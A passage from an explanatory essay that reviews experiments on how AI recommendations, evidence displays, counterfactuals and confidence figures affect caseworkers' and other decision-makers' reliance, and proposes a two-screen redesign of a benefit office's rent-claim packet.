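The three designs did about equally well, but they would take very different amounts of a benefit office's time. A 30-second wait is a small part of a twenty-minute case. Deciding first takes a few seconds if the caseworker was going to read the whole file anyway, but most of the twenty minutes if she was hoping to use the software instead of reading it.

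Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also protects against over-reliance less than it seems to. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people questions about planning meals for diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases.

Professionals may instead rely too little on AI advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite experiments in which radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

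The experiment closest to official work, described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), had 373 participants and concerned the risk that psychiatric patients will be violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, and they did worst with people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and her colleagues had also found a hint of this difference. On their stricter measure, forcing clearly helped only the people who enjoyed thinking hard, though both groups improved at picking out the ingredient.

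An agency might still ask officials for a first decision in a sample of cases to measure reliance, but that is a weaker reason to ask for one in every case.

### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) that software should stop making recommendations and instead help people weigh the possibilities they are considering. A caseworker deciding whether a man has been overpaid would pick either answer, and the software would show her the evidence for and against it. This is meant to stop her from fixing on one answer and reading everything else as support for it.

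Le and colleagues built a version using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of fact x for option h = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares how common a fact is when the option is true with how common it is otherwise. Suppose 30% of overpaid applicants had a large fall in income, compared with 15% of other applicants. The fall is twice as common among the overpaid, so its weight is log 2, or about 0.69 in favour of overpayment. If 10% of overpaid applicants had worked for the same employer for four years, compared with 30% of the others, that fact has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.10. The caseworker would see one fact on each side, with the second counting for more.

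If the office overpays 30 applicants in every 100, the odds that an applicant is overpaid start at 3 to 7. The first fact doubles them and the second divides them by three, which leaves 2 to 7, or a chance of about 22%. This calculation is right only if the two facts are unrelated both among overpaid applicants and among the rest. Otherwise it counts some of the same evidence twice.

In the main experiment, 302 people recruited online judged whether twelve houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

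| | Recommendation, with evidence for it | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole study | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices agreed with far more of the AI's right answers than people who saw evidence for its answer but not the answer itself. They also agreed with far fewer of its wrong answers than people who saw a recommendation. They were slightly better at estimating how likely each price was, and they took no longer.

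But the AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. If an office's software were right 80% of the time and its staff behaved like these participants, replacing the recommendation with evidence would prevent about four wrong answers in every 100 cases but lead to about five new ones. The evidence can also mislead people. For one house, it strongly suggested a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a smaller follow-up chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

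A second test the same year found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked how likely each was to earn more than the median income. People who could call up evidence for and against had the worst average score of the five groups, and people who saw only a recommendation had the best, though differences of this size could easily arise by chance when everyone judges just four cases. Those who could call up evidence took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of them opened both sides every time.

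The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain their conflicting results. Le's participants, for instance, saw the evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz also had a group like that, but it did no better than the group given only a recommendation.

Miller concedes that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale. This describes a benefit office with thousands of applications a month, so his proposal probably suits a child protection team with one difficult report better than a benefit caseworker.

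### Documents beside the advice

The caseworker has the simpler need of finding the right page. If clicking the reason "declared income 40% below last year's" opened the payslips, she would spend less time looking for them, and the cost-benefit account of checking predicts that she would check more often.

*Show me the evidence* gives some support for this. The researchers asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight factual claims, each shown with an AI's verdict. The two documents behind the verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers note that in earlier studies that linked to outside websites, 10 to 28% of people clicked the links.

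Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. The documents may have helped, but every group had them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Being cautious was also easier here than in a benefit office, because choosing "do more research" ended the task and nobody had to do the research.

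The researchers did vary the explanations, which they assigned at random. Of the people who saw only the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who also read an explanation. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence than a correlation that reasons can take the place of checking. People with explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations referred to passages in the documents, so a reader could often learn what she needed without opening them, whereas a list of risk factors gives her much less information.

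People who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more and the documents less. Trust could be the cause or the result. Someone who distrusts the system may check the documents for that reason, or may have lost trust after finding that the documents contradict it.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants also tried to guess which documents were reliable. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An office that links reasons to records should therefore say where each record came from and how old it is, or staff will judge the records by their appearance.

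### What would have changed the advice

A caseworker can learn from a counterfactual explanation whether correcting a factor would change the recommendation, which she can't learn from a list of factors. For example, if the explanation reads "Without the earlier closed claim, the score would be 0.52 and the recommendation would be to pay", she knows that a minute spent checking that claim could change the outcome.

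The experiment that people cite in favour of this format comes from *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). It asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. For each application, the counterfactual group saw three altered versions that would have led the AI to the opposite prediction.

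In the paper's main test, the estimated benefit to accuracy was similar for counterfactuals (0.39, p = .0149) and lists of influential factors (0.34, p = .0349) on the model's log-odds scale. Neither result met the researchers' threshold of .01, and no two groups differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. The paper's summary nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved accuracy and that lists of factors did not.

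The stronger claim comes from an analysis they ran afterwards, which separated right predictions from wrong ones. It found that counterfactuals improved accuracy less when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and shifted reliance towards right predictions. Both results would be consistent with counterfactuals mainly helping people reject bad advice, which is what an agency would want. Establishing that would take a new experiment, especially as Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals was almost zero.

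Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than lists of factors, and judges have had the same trouble. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, the study of the bail tool, tested counterfactuals on eight sitting judges. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the counterfactuals, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Those counterfactuals described a defendant with a different past. A caseworker might react better to one about a record that could be wrong.

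### Confidence and reasons for doubt

Showing people the AI's confidence adds a second or two per case, and they respond to it. In the loan experiment, the odds that a participant followed the AI were about 3.4 times higher when its confidence was high. That is useful if confident predictions are more often right. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Cau and Spano acknowledge that their model's confidence was not calibrated, and their participants tended to follow the model when it was confident but wrong.

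In the diabetes experiment, accuracy rose significantly among people who saw confidence levels, but not among those who got questions from the AI that were meant to make them reflect. Each format was tested on only 18 people, so this is a poor basis for choosing between them.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined part of the loan data with data from a similar experiment on job applicants. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. Showing factors specific to the case raised the odds by about 46% compared with showing a general summary of the model, regardless of confidence.

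When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of the format seemed to depend on whether people enjoy effortful thinking. People who don't enjoy it copied the AI's mistake less often when they saw the factors for that case (roughly 11%, compared with 28% for those who saw the summary). People who do enjoy it copied the mistake more often when they saw the factors (24%, compared with 17%), perhaps because they persuaded themselves that the AI was right. But the finding rests on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = .041), and the full loan experiment had found no difference in accuracy between the two groups. This is too little evidence for an agency to give its staff a personality test and tailor their screens to the results.

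An explanation can also cover the reasons for an AI's uncertainty. One group in the fact-checking experiment read explanations of which passages had raised or lowered the AI's certainty, such as two documents that contradicted each other. This group followed 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for people who read an ordinary explanation and 36% for people who read none. The differences could be due to chance. Some readers also found the explanations confusing, and one called them "very contradictory".

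The "moderate" confidence line in the original rent packet would be hard to defend on any of this evidence, because the caseworker doesn't know what "moderate" means or whether anyone has checked the rating.

### Similar cases and opposing arguments

Another way to help people judge advice is to show them cases similar to the one they are deciding. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, who each diagnosed twelve chest X-rays. For some of these, the screen showed the AI's diagnosis with four other X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the same condition. The physicians could compare these with their patient's X-ray to check the diagnosis itself, as Fok and Weld recommend.

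| Share of diagnoses that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| With a heat map | 65% | 25% |
| With comparison X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The comparison X-rays raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was right and did not raise it when the AI was wrong. The intervals are wide (57 to 81% for comparison X-rays, 51 to 76% for the diagnosis alone), so the five-point gain may be due to chance. The paper gives 70% as the "overall" accuracy with this format, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. Since the AI was right about two thirds of the X-rays, overall accuracy is nearer 55%, against about 52% for the diagnosis alone.

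The software retrieved only images that matched its own diagnosis, so the format unsurprisingly failed to expose mistakes. Showing the caseworker four past applicants who had been overpaid would be as one-sided as the list. A benefit office would also have to show her similar applicants who had not been overpaid, and protect the privacy of all of them. Reading even four short files would take up much of her twenty minutes, whereas she would need only seconds to read a count of how similar cases turned out.

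The software could also write the best case against its own recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that have had positive effects on reliance, but a second opinion normally comes from another adviser, who may make different mistakes. One model arguing both sides adds no new information. Bansal's law questions also showed that someone can easily write equally polished arguments for a right and a wrong answer. If every packet contained two such arguments, a strong recommendation and a weak one would look alike, and the caseworker would have twice as much to read. When the used-car buyers saw conflicting verdicts, they carried on as if they hadn't seen them.

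Showing a single fact that lowered the score would avoid most of these problems. The fact is short, the caseworker can check it, and the software can list it only if the model used it.

### The rent packet rewritten

The best-supported of these ideas pull in different directions. The caseworker should ideally form a view before she sees the recommendation, but she needs help finding the right documents while she is forming it. One solution is to split the packet in two. The first screen would contain no score:

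- Check first: an earlier claim closed for missing documents. Open the claim record and compare the date of birth with the applicant's.
- Also raised the score: declared income 40% below last year's. Open the payslips.
- Lowered the score most: four years with the same employer.
- The model did not see: the payslips, the tenancy agreement or the employer's letter.

She would then record "pay", "withhold" or "unsure", and the second screen would appear:

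- Recommendation: withhold payment and investigate (score 0.71, cutoff 0.60).
- Without the earlier claim, the score would be 0.52 and the recommendation would be to pay.
- Of every 100 past applicants with a score close to this one, 29 had not been overpaid.

The software puts the claim first because removing it would reverse the recommendation, so it doesn't have to detect that the claim belongs to another man. If removing any one of several facts would reverse the recommendation, the office could choose the one its clerks most often record wrongly. The last line replaces "moderate" confidence with a figure. The office can check that figure against its own investigations for high scores, because it investigates most of the people who get them, but it would know much less about its mistakes among people with low scores.

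Hiding the score on the first screen is risky. Le's participants disagreed with 41% of the AI's right answers when they saw the evidence for an answer but not the answer itself. The caseworker would at least see evidence on both sides and learn the recommendation before deciding, but by then she might be reluctant to change her mind, like the radiologists who read the X-ray first.

| Element | Tested with officials? | Evidence from other people |
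|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Not compared with seeing the advice first, though teams in Douglas County worked in this order | Less over-reliance, no gain in overall accuracy; no benefit in the violence-risk experiment |
| A fact to check, with a link to the record | Not separately; the Dane County printout gave the supporting facts without links | People often opened documents on the same screen, but nobody tested the effect on accuracy |
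| The strongest factor against the score | No | Two experiments on evidence for and against, with conflicting results |
| What the model did not see | No | None of these experiments tested it |
| What would change the recommendation | Eight judges, who ignored it | A possible gain in the loan experiment; none in Haag's pooled results |
| Error rate on similar cases | Not measured; caseworkers in Douglas County had a chart of outcomes for each score and never discussed it | Overall accuracy figures helped readers of hotel reviews |
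| Score, with or without a recommendation | Yes, in the trials in Wisconsin and Colorado | Many experiments |

Nobody has tested these elements together, and they may distract from one another. The line about what the model was not given has the least research behind it, but it is among the most useful for this applicant. It shows the caseworker that the score does not account for the letter explaining why the applicant's income fell. The line also takes almost no effort to produce, because the office knows which documents it did not give the model.
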